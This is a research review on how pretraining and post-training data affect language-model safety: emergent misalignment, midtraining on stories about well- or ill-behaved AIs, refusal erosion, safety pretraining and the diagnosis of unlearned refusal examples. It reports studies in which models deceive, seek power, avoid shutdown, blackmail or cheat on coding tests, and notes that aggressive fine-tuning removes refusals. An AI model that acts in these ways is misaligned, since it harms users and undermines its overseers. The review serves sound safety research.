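Good pretraining didn't protect the models from narrow harmful data. After LoRA fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four models became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Text about evil AIs is therefore probably not necessary for emergent misalignment. But the filter left in stories about human villains, so a malicious persona could still have come from those.

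### What the questions measure

The ordinary model's score of 45% is close to the 50% that a model would get by choosing at random. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because each question appeared in both orders. Among the main models, the ordinary one had the strongest bias towards one position, so its high rate may partly reflect trouble with the format rather than a tendency to misbehave. The synthetic documents may have helped by making it clear which option an AI would take.

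The documents also closely resembled the questions. On average, each of the 2,671 scenarios had about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and picked the better action. The effect extended to the questions without matching documents, where the rate before post-training was 6% instead of 40%. But the same language model had written both sets of questions, in the same format and on similar themes. Stories about kind AIs in everyday settings helped much less, perhaps because only a small part of each story was about what the AI did.

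On personality tests, which are less closely related to the documents, post-training removed most of the differences between the models in traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Because pretraining is expensive, the team did only one run per condition, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test of a stronger model on more realistic tasks. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs and another on 230,000 about misbehaving AIs. A third copy skipped this step. All three then learned to reason through SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, code and similar tasks.

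On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most chat tests, the copy pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs and the copy pretrained on text about misbehaving AIs did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy pretrained on neither. The well-behaved-AI copy did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misbehaving-AI copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems that can only be passed by cheating, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

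This is good evidence that the effect doesn't automatically extend to realistic behaviour. It doesn't test whether safety training overrides pretraining, because OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. The documents also appeared only in midtraining and amounted to about 340 million tokens. Other kinds of documents may work better, such as those about a model's intended principles used in Anthropic's model spec midtraining.

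### Differences that show up only later

Two models can behave alike after post-training and still differ in how they respond to the next round of training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed some of the post-training data into pretraining, post-trained every model until its validation loss stopped improving, then fine-tuned it on an unrelated subject. They used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and data about music, chemistry and following instructions.

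In the experiment with music followed by chemistry, early exposure to music hardly changed the loss on music right after post-training. But after the models learned chemistry, those with more early exposure had forgotten less about music. Seeing more music in total doesn't fully explain this, because when Feng and colleagues fixed the total and moved part of it from post-training into pretraining, the loss on music was worse right after post-training but better after the chemistry stage. They measured loss rather than behaviour, and the data was unrelated to safety.

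Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for the same kind of hidden difference in refusals. They took an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, pretrained on 49 billion tokens, and continued pretraining six copies in different ways for another 500 million tokens. One copy trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which paired harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. After the same SFT, all six refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then trained them with DPO on general preference data and measured refusal erosion, the drop in the refusal rate during DPO. In a separate experiment, two copies trained on both web text and safety text, in opposite orders. The table gives the erosion in percentage points.

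| Source of harmful prompts | Web text only | Safety text only | Web text, then safety text | Safety text, then web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Safety text made refusals more durable, but only when it came last. Adding 500 million tokens of web text afterwards cancelled its effect. Maths text didn't make refusals more durable, and neither did text about values and AI governance, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. Safety text also helped when the models were trained by reinforcement learning to find greatest common divisors. Both models learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 17 points in the one with web text and by 6 points in the one with safety text.

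The effect also shrank as the same 500 million tokens became a smaller part of training. The advantage in refusal was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. At 504 billion, the results varied so much between runs that the advantage could be zero. If the effect depends on safety text's share of the data, a model like Olmo 3, with 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, would need about 59 billion tokens of safety text to reach the 1% that worked here.

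The surviving habit was also cruder than safety, since the copy with safety text refused more harmless requests too. A classifier that rated the harmfulness of the answers found at most a weak difference. Lu and colleagues therefore showed that a trace can go undetected in ordinary tests after SFT, but that the habit it preserves may not be the one a developer wants.

### Safety pretraining

A more ambitious approach puts safety material into a large part of pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Pratyush Maini and others rewrote harmful web documents to keep the information but explain the dangers, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses. Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters.

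*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, a normally pretrained model of the same size, after both had received the same safety post-training. At first, SafeLM complied with 0.2% of harmful requests and SmolLM2 with 2.6%. After one epoch of fine-tuning on school maths, the rates rose to 0.8% and 14.2%, so a small gap between the models became a large one.

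But SafeLM is a much weaker model. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, barely above chance, while SmolLM2 scored 49.6%. A model that knows little may also be worse at writing harmful answers. The safety text may not have caused SafeLM's low score, since models in a related study of timing scored similarly low on maths and common-sense questions whether or not they had seen safety text.

That study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), is a cleaner comparison. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten documents and refusals from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. The last group trained only on text that was already safe. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals.

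With ordinary sampling, the models that began seeing safety material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest after instruction tuning, although they had seen less of it than the model that had it from the start. After further fine-tuning on maths, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. Before instruction tuning, the models that saw only safe text were the least safe. Removing harmful text is therefore a poor substitute for explaining what is wrong with it. Tice and colleagues likewise found that adding examples of good AI behaviour worked much better than filtering out examples of bad behaviour.

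These studies disagree on the best time to add such data. Lu and colleagues needed it at the very end, whereas Sam and colleagues got good results from an early start. The amounts may explain part of this. Later web text can overwrite what a model learns from a single block of safety text, but in the timing study, every model that received safety text kept receiving it until pretraining ended.

### Where cognitive biases come from

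Developers train models to refuse on purpose, but post-training affects some other behaviour only by accident. Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied more than 30 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on both of two instruction datasets. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the instructions. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds changed the biases somewhat, but not enough to hide this pattern.

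Here pretraining clearly mattered more than post-training. But the instruction datasets weren't designed to correct these biases, so there was little reason to expect them to. The experiment shows where a behaviour comes from when nobody trains against it, but not what would happen if someone did.

### Could better post-training remove the trace?

The same limitation applies to the four models trained on different text about AI. Their safety training dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic requests and dangerous information, while the questions were about deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. The 60% or more of the gap that survived is therefore what remained after safety training aimed mostly at other problems.

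The preference stage may also have been gentle. The paper lists a $\beta$ of 5. With the standard DPO loss and 90% agreement, perfect training would then move the log ratio of two responses by only about 0.44 nats, compared with 22 nats at a $\beta$ of 0.1. (Some versions of DPO divide each log-probability by the length of the response, and with one of those the limit would be much looser.)

A model can reach a similar score without specially added stories about good AIs. Tice and colleagues tested the released Olmo 3 7B on the same questions, and with no system prompt it chose the worse action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% of their best model. Olmo had about ten times as much pretraining and also went through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. Kutasov and colleagues also greatly improved Claude through post-training alone, using transcripts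 with ethical reasoning.

Shang and colleagues tried to make SmolLM2, a normally pretrained model, as durably safe as SafeLM. SmolLM2 wrote responses to prompts from the safety-pretraining data, and training moved its probabilities at each token towards SafeLM's. After the fine-tuning on maths, it complied with 5.2% of harmful requests, a rise of 5.0 points. The rise was 11.6 points with ordinary safety training and 0.6 for SafeLM itself, so the method closed about 60% of the gap. The trained model also kept SmolLM2's general abilities, so SafeLM's safety is unlikely to come only from its being a weaker model.

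The benefit depended on the student learning from its own responses. When it learned from responses SafeLM had written, compliance rose to 15.5% after the maths stage, no better than with ordinary safety training. Using its own responses probably helped because it corrected the mistakes the student was likely to make. Larger Llama models also benefited, though less, with compliance of about 12% after the maths stage instead of 17% to 19%.

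Some of SafeLM's durability didn't transfer to the student. When at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, the student did no better than a model with ordinary safety training, while SafeLM remained much safer. This is the best evidence here that pretraining can give a model something that current post-training doesn't, but it comes from one small model and a comparison with only a few training methods.

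Researchers would have to train directly against a trace and fail to remove it to show that it can't be removed. They could take the model pretrained on ordinary text about AI, add growing amounts of post-training against deception and power-seeking, and test it in new situations and after further fine-tuning. The case for a lasting limit would be much stronger if the model's rate of misaligned behaviour levelled off well above that of the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs, however much data they added and whichever method they used.

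## What should developers do with alignment examples a model does not learn?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the burglary refusal and the model still gives instructions. The developer could delete the example, correct it or train harder on it, and the right choice depends on why the model failed. Xue and colleagues conclude from their experiments that no single remedy suits every unlearned example. For example, training harder helps if training was too short but does harm if the label was wrong.

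### Diagnosing one example

Before looking for a cause, the developer should read a few dozen of the model's answers to the prompt. If they all refuse but are worded differently from the example, the high loss comes from phrasing and the example needs no fixing. If some give instructions, the checks below can narrow down the cause.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Read the label and search for similar prompts | The response is wrong | Labelling mistake |
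| | Similar prompts have helpful answers | Conflict within the dataset |
| Sample the starting model's own answers | It already refuses | Other fine-tuning data undid the refusal |
| | Its answers vary | It has no settled response, or doesn't recognize the danger |
| | It helps almost every time | Conflict with earlier training |
| Train with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, each at its own best learning rate | Only full fine-tuning works | Adapter too small, or attached to the wrong layers |
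| Raise the learning rate or the number of epochs | The model now refuses | Training was too short or too weak |
| | It refuses only if it trains on this example alone | Other examples outweigh this one |
| | It fails even then | A fault in the set-up, such as a cut-off response |
| Test reworded prompts | It refuses only the original wording | Memorization without the behaviour |
| | It also refuses harmless prompts with similar words | It learned the wrong cue |

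Developers should check the label first because enough training can make a model fit almost anything. A developer who starts by adding epochs might conclude that a mislabelled example only needed more training. When developers search for similar prompts, they should compare the model's internal representations as well as the words, since prompts that look different to a person can still affect each other in training. If two identical prompts have opposite answers, the developer has to decide which answer is right.

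For the second check, it also helps to compare the loss before and after fine-tuning. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, use this difference to select data:

$$m_t = \ell_t - \ell_0$$

Let $m_t = \ell_t - \ell_0$, where $\ell_0$ is the starting model's loss on an example and $\ell_t$ is the loss after $t$ training steps. If the loss has fallen from 9.2 to 6.2, the model still fails, but $m_t$ is −3 and more epochs will probably help. A value near zero means training has barely moved the model on this example, and a positive value means the rest of the data is raising its loss. For a refusal, the developer should calculate $m_t$ on the first few tokens, because the average over the whole response mostly reflects easy tokens.

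If the starting model confidently helps the burglar, the example has to override an existing answer. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of varied documents to implant an implausible fact, so one refusal in one wording may well not be enough. A developer who controls pretraining could change that data, but trying more varied fine-tuning examples first is much cheaper.

An adapter is often enough for safety training. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) used LoRA adapters to train a guardrail, a separate model that judges whether a user's prompt is safe. It outperformed fully fine-tuned models in most comparisons. Those models also used different reasoning data and a different objective, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of LoRA, but they give developers little reason to suspect adapter size first when a model doesn't learn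 an example.

The runs with a higher learning rate or more epochs are for diagnosis only. Aggressive fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, as it did in experiments by Guo and colleagues, so a setting that teaches the model one refusal could damage many others.

The reworded prompts should include harmless ones that sound dangerous. XSTest, a public test set, includes such prompts, like a question that uses "kill" to mean ending a computer process. Islam and colleagues report that their guardrail wrongly flagged 4.8% of these harmless prompts.

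### Choosing likely responses or skipping learned ones

A model may fail to learn an example because the response is unlike anything it would write, in which case the developer can keep the prompt and look for a better response. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) do this for whole datasets in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to each prompt from different models, calculates the probability of each response under the starting model, and trains on the most probable.

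Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5% on a set of benchmarks after training on the responses GRAPE chose for about 81,000 coding, maths and logic prompts. It averaged 38.8% after training on responses to the same prompts from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool, and 31.7% after training on three times as many randomly chosen responses. GRAPE's gains over these two alternatives were largest for Qwen2.5-7B, at 13.8 and 17.3 points. In a second experiment, with existing post-training data from Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, training on 350,000 responses chosen by GRAPE beat training on all 1.58 million by 2.7 to 6.1 points, depending on the model.

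The most probable response isn't always the best one to train on. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4% when Zhang and colleagues trained it on responses from an already fine-tuned version of itself, compared with 36.8% when they trained it on the original responses. They attribute such declines to a loss of variety.

GRAPE suits safety data in one respect, because it keeps every prompt and changes only the response. But the developer has to remove unsafe responses from the pool first, since the starting model may assign a higher probability to a half-compliant answer than to any refusal. Always choosing the most probable refusal could also make the wording less varied, and Huang and colleagues found that models with one fixed refusal lost their safety faster.

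TailSFT looks like the opposite rule. At each training step, it drops the sequences in the batch whose loss has fallen the most since training began (those with the lowest $m_t$) and trains on the rest. Malladi and colleagues designed it to prepare models for reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only answers that the model samples. They therefore care more about coverage, measured as the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, than about accuracy on one attempt.

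SFT can improve the first and harm the second. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try solves it at least once in 16 attempts with probability $1 - (1-p)^{16}$. The table applies this formula to two made-up problems.

| | One attempt, before SFT | One attempt, after SFT | 16 attempts, before SFT | 16 attempts, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10% | 2% | 81% | 28% |
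| Problem B | 15% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| Average | 12.5% | 31% | 87% | 64% |

Single-attempt accuracy more than doubles, but reinforcement learning would now often find nothing to reward on problem A.

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 3 7B on one maths dataset and three coding datasets, and compared TailSFT with ordinary SFT across 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. TailSFT raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts in 15 of them. The largest gain, from 24.2% to 41.0%, was on a test of predicting a program's output. Single-attempt accuracy rose in nine combinations and fell in the other nine.

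They then trained both kinds of model further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Afterwards, the TailSFT models scored higher on single attempts in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In one comparison, on programming problems, the TailSFT model scored lower before reinforcement learning (51.4% versus 53.0%) but higher afterwards (73.5% versus 69.6%).

Malladi and colleagues also give a way to predict when their method will help. They estimate the chance that the model solves each problem within 16 attempts, before and after ordinary SFT, and divide the total decrease by the total increase. For the two problems above, this ratio is about 7. In all 11 cases where the ratio exceeded 1, TailSFT improved coverage or left it almost unchanged.

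GRAPE and TailSFT conflict less than they seem to. GRAPE selects among responses to the same prompt before training, to get the best model straight after SFT, while TailSFT selects among examples during training, to get the best starting point for reinforcement learning. A developer could use GRAPE to choose the responses and TailSFT to decide when to stop training on each.

For safety, though, coverage is the wrong measure of a finished model. A model that refuses the burglar at least once in 16 attempts isn't safe, and even one that refuses 90% of the time has an 81% chance of helping at least once in 16 attempts. Coverage matters only if a later stage will reward refusals, because the model must sometimes refuse for that stage to have anything to reward. TailSFT also can't distinguish an unlearned example from one with nothing to learn. It keeps an example in training when the loss stays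 high, even if the cause is random phrasing or a wrong label that the model hasn't learned.

How much the starting model already knows may matter more than either rule. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) recommends training on all tokens when the base model is weak at a task, but concentrating on those it already gives a medium or high probability when it is strong. A model can be good at recognizing openly harmful requests and bad at recognizing disguised ones, so a single rule may not suit a whole safety dataset.

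### Good SFT scores and later training

TailSFT's results are an example of a wider problem, which is that a model's score after SFT can be a poor guide to its score after reinforcement learning. Developers usually choose between fine-tuned models by their SFT scores. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested how well those scores predict the result of reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using over a million GPU hours, and tested them on seven maths benchmarks. In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

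Repeated data and easy data both made SFT scores a misleading guide to performance after reinforcement learning. Training for eight epochs on the same examples, rather than two, gave a better score after SFT but a worse one after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores quickly because those solutions resembled what the model already wrote, but the final score was lower than with randomly chosen solutions. With Qwen3-4B, more SFT greatly improved the SFT score, but the score after reinforcement learning fell.

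Two other measurements predicted the final ranking of models better than SFT score did. When Kang and colleagues varied the number of examples and epochs for Llama 3 8B, ranking the models by SFT score gave a correlation of 0.75 with their final ranking, compared with 0.94 for loss on held-out solutions and 0.95 for the chance of success within 64 attempts. When they varied the choice of training data instead, success within 64 attempts still predicted the final ranking well (0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for a Mistral model). Held-out loss didn't apply there, because losses on different kinds of solution aren't comparable.

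The models that Kopiczko and colleagues trained for 32 epochs reasoned better despite a higher held-out loss, but by Kang's measurements they may be poor starting points for reinforcement learning. Some repetition is still worthwhile, since in most of Kang's experiments two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

### Changing the objective

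A developer can also keep every example and change what the loss asks of the model. Ordinary SFT pushes each demonstrated token towards a probability of 1, whatever the starting model thought of it. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoFT*, replace this with a softer target. They set a floor $\tau$ and require only that the demonstrated token reach it. If the starting model gives the token a probability $p_0$ and its whole prediction is $\pi_0$, the target is

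$$q = a \cdot \text{one-hot} + (1 - a)\,\pi_0, \qquad a = \frac{\max(\tau - p_0,\, 0)}{1 - p_0}$$

With $p_0 = 0.1$ and a floor of 0.7, $a$ is two thirds. The demonstrated token's target probability is 0.7, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.3 in the same proportions as before. If the demonstrated token already has a probability of 0.8, the model's old prediction remains the target. The floor varies between responses so that each target closes a chosen fraction of the distance to ordinary SFT.

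Jing and colleagues trained three Qwen models on demonstrations of either reasoning or tool use from several teachers. SoFT improved 22 of 24 benchmark scores, left one unchanged and slightly lowered the other. On held-out text, SoFT shifted the models' predictions away from the starting model's about a tenth as much as ordinary SFT did. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the combined score was 62.9 before training, 59.5 after ordinary SFT and 65.9 after SoFT.

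Fitting the demonstrations more closely didn't produce better models. In the smallest model, SoFT moved the probabilities of the demonstrated tokens 7% of the way from their starting values to certainty, and gave the best combined score of the methods tested. Another method moved them 41% of the way and left the model worse than before training. Jing and colleagues haven't yet tested how SoFT affects later reinforcement learning.

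The soft target can still teach a refusal when the model is confident in a different answer, whereas the entropy weighting of Diao and colleagues nearly stops learning in that case. Suppose the starting model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and the refusal's first token 0.01. With a floor of 0.7, the first push on the refusal token is 0.69, compared with 0.99 in ordinary SFT. But the target still gives "Sure" a probability of 0.29, so a model that matched it perfectly would begin to help the burglar in more than a quarter of its answers. A developer would need a floor close to 1 on the tokens that decide between helping and refusing, which amounts to ordinary SFT for those tokens.

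Islam and colleagues give such tokens more weight. Before judging a prompt, their guardrail writes the best case that it is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. These take up to 88 tokens, and the verdict itself is a single word. If the whole output has 120 tokens and the verdict is one of them, ordinary SFT gives the verdict less than 1% of the weight. The alternative loss takes a separate average for each part of the output and then adds the averages:

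$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{verdict}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda_{\text{explanation}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}} + \lambda_{\text{winner}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{winner}} + \lambda_{\text{reasoning}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + \lambda_{\text{format}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{format}}$$

The winner is a word before the verdict that names the stronger case. A further term, left out here, encourages the comparison to agree with the correct case. They chose weights of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives the verdict 37% of the weight on tokens.

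They measured performance by F1, which is high only if a guardrail catches most unsafe prompts and raises few false alarms. On one dataset, a guardrail trained with ordinary SFT scored 83.9 without reasoning and 77.8 with it, so the long reasoning seems to have outweighed the verdict in training. With the new loss, the reasoning guardrail scored 87.1. Varying the weights one at a time between 0.05 and 1 kept F1 between 87.0 and 88.7 on development data. The exact weights matter little, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging the parts separately.

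A developer could treat a refusal's opening words the same way, although Islam and colleagues tested only guardrails. The method would also strengthen the effect of any wrong label, and a model trained mostly on opening words might learn how refusals begin without learning which requests are harmful.

### What an average score hides

Deleting hard examples is the riskiest remedy for safety data. Selective DPO, which deletes them, raised win rates but lowered maths scores. Deletion can also make a model worse at handling a rare danger, and the average score may not show it.

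Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples includes 100 that cover a rare dangerous situation, such as a user planning to poison someone. In 50 of these the user states the plan openly, and in the other 50 the user disguises it as a question about food safety. If the disguised examples are hard enough that all 50 are among the 1,000 with the highest loss, deleting the hardest 10% of the dataset removes every disguised example and halves the coverage of the situation.

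The next table gives made-up but plausible results on a test with the same mixture.

| Test prompts | Share of test | Correct, all data | Correct, hardest 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Poisoning, open | 0.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Poisoning, disguised | 0.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Average | 100% | 89.7% | 91.5% |

The model does better on ordinary examples after the deletion because many of the deleted examples were mislabelled or confusing. The average rises by almost two points, even though the failure rate on disguised poisoning prompts rises from 60% to 90%. If the model failed on every one of those prompts, the average would still be 91.1%, and the deletion would still look like an improvement. Filtering by influence carries the same risk if the developer judges it by the average.

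Work on image classifiers has found a similar problem with averages. *DRoP* (2024) introduces a method that deletes more training data from the easy groups and protects the small groups on which a model does badly. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most birds appear against their usual background, the average accuracy of models trained on the remaining data fell rapidly as more was deleted. That average weighted each group by its share of the training data, so protecting the rare groups did little to raise it.

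Developers can avoid the worst of this by limiting how much a filter may delete from any one group. They should also read the hard examples in rare groups before deleting any, to see whether they are faulty or just difficult. Reading 1,000 examples is a lot of work, but reading the 50 disguised ones takes an hour or two.

Developers should also report results by group, along with the number of training examples in each group and the number the filter removed. Rare groups need extra test prompts, because a test of 1,000 prompts with the same mixture would contain only ten about poisoning. A model that handled all ten correctly could still have a true failure rate of about 26% (at 95% confidence).

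Further training can make these group results out of date. Some of the models that Lu and colleagues trained refused about equally often after SFT but lost very different shares of their refusals in later training. Developers should therefore measure each group again after every stage.
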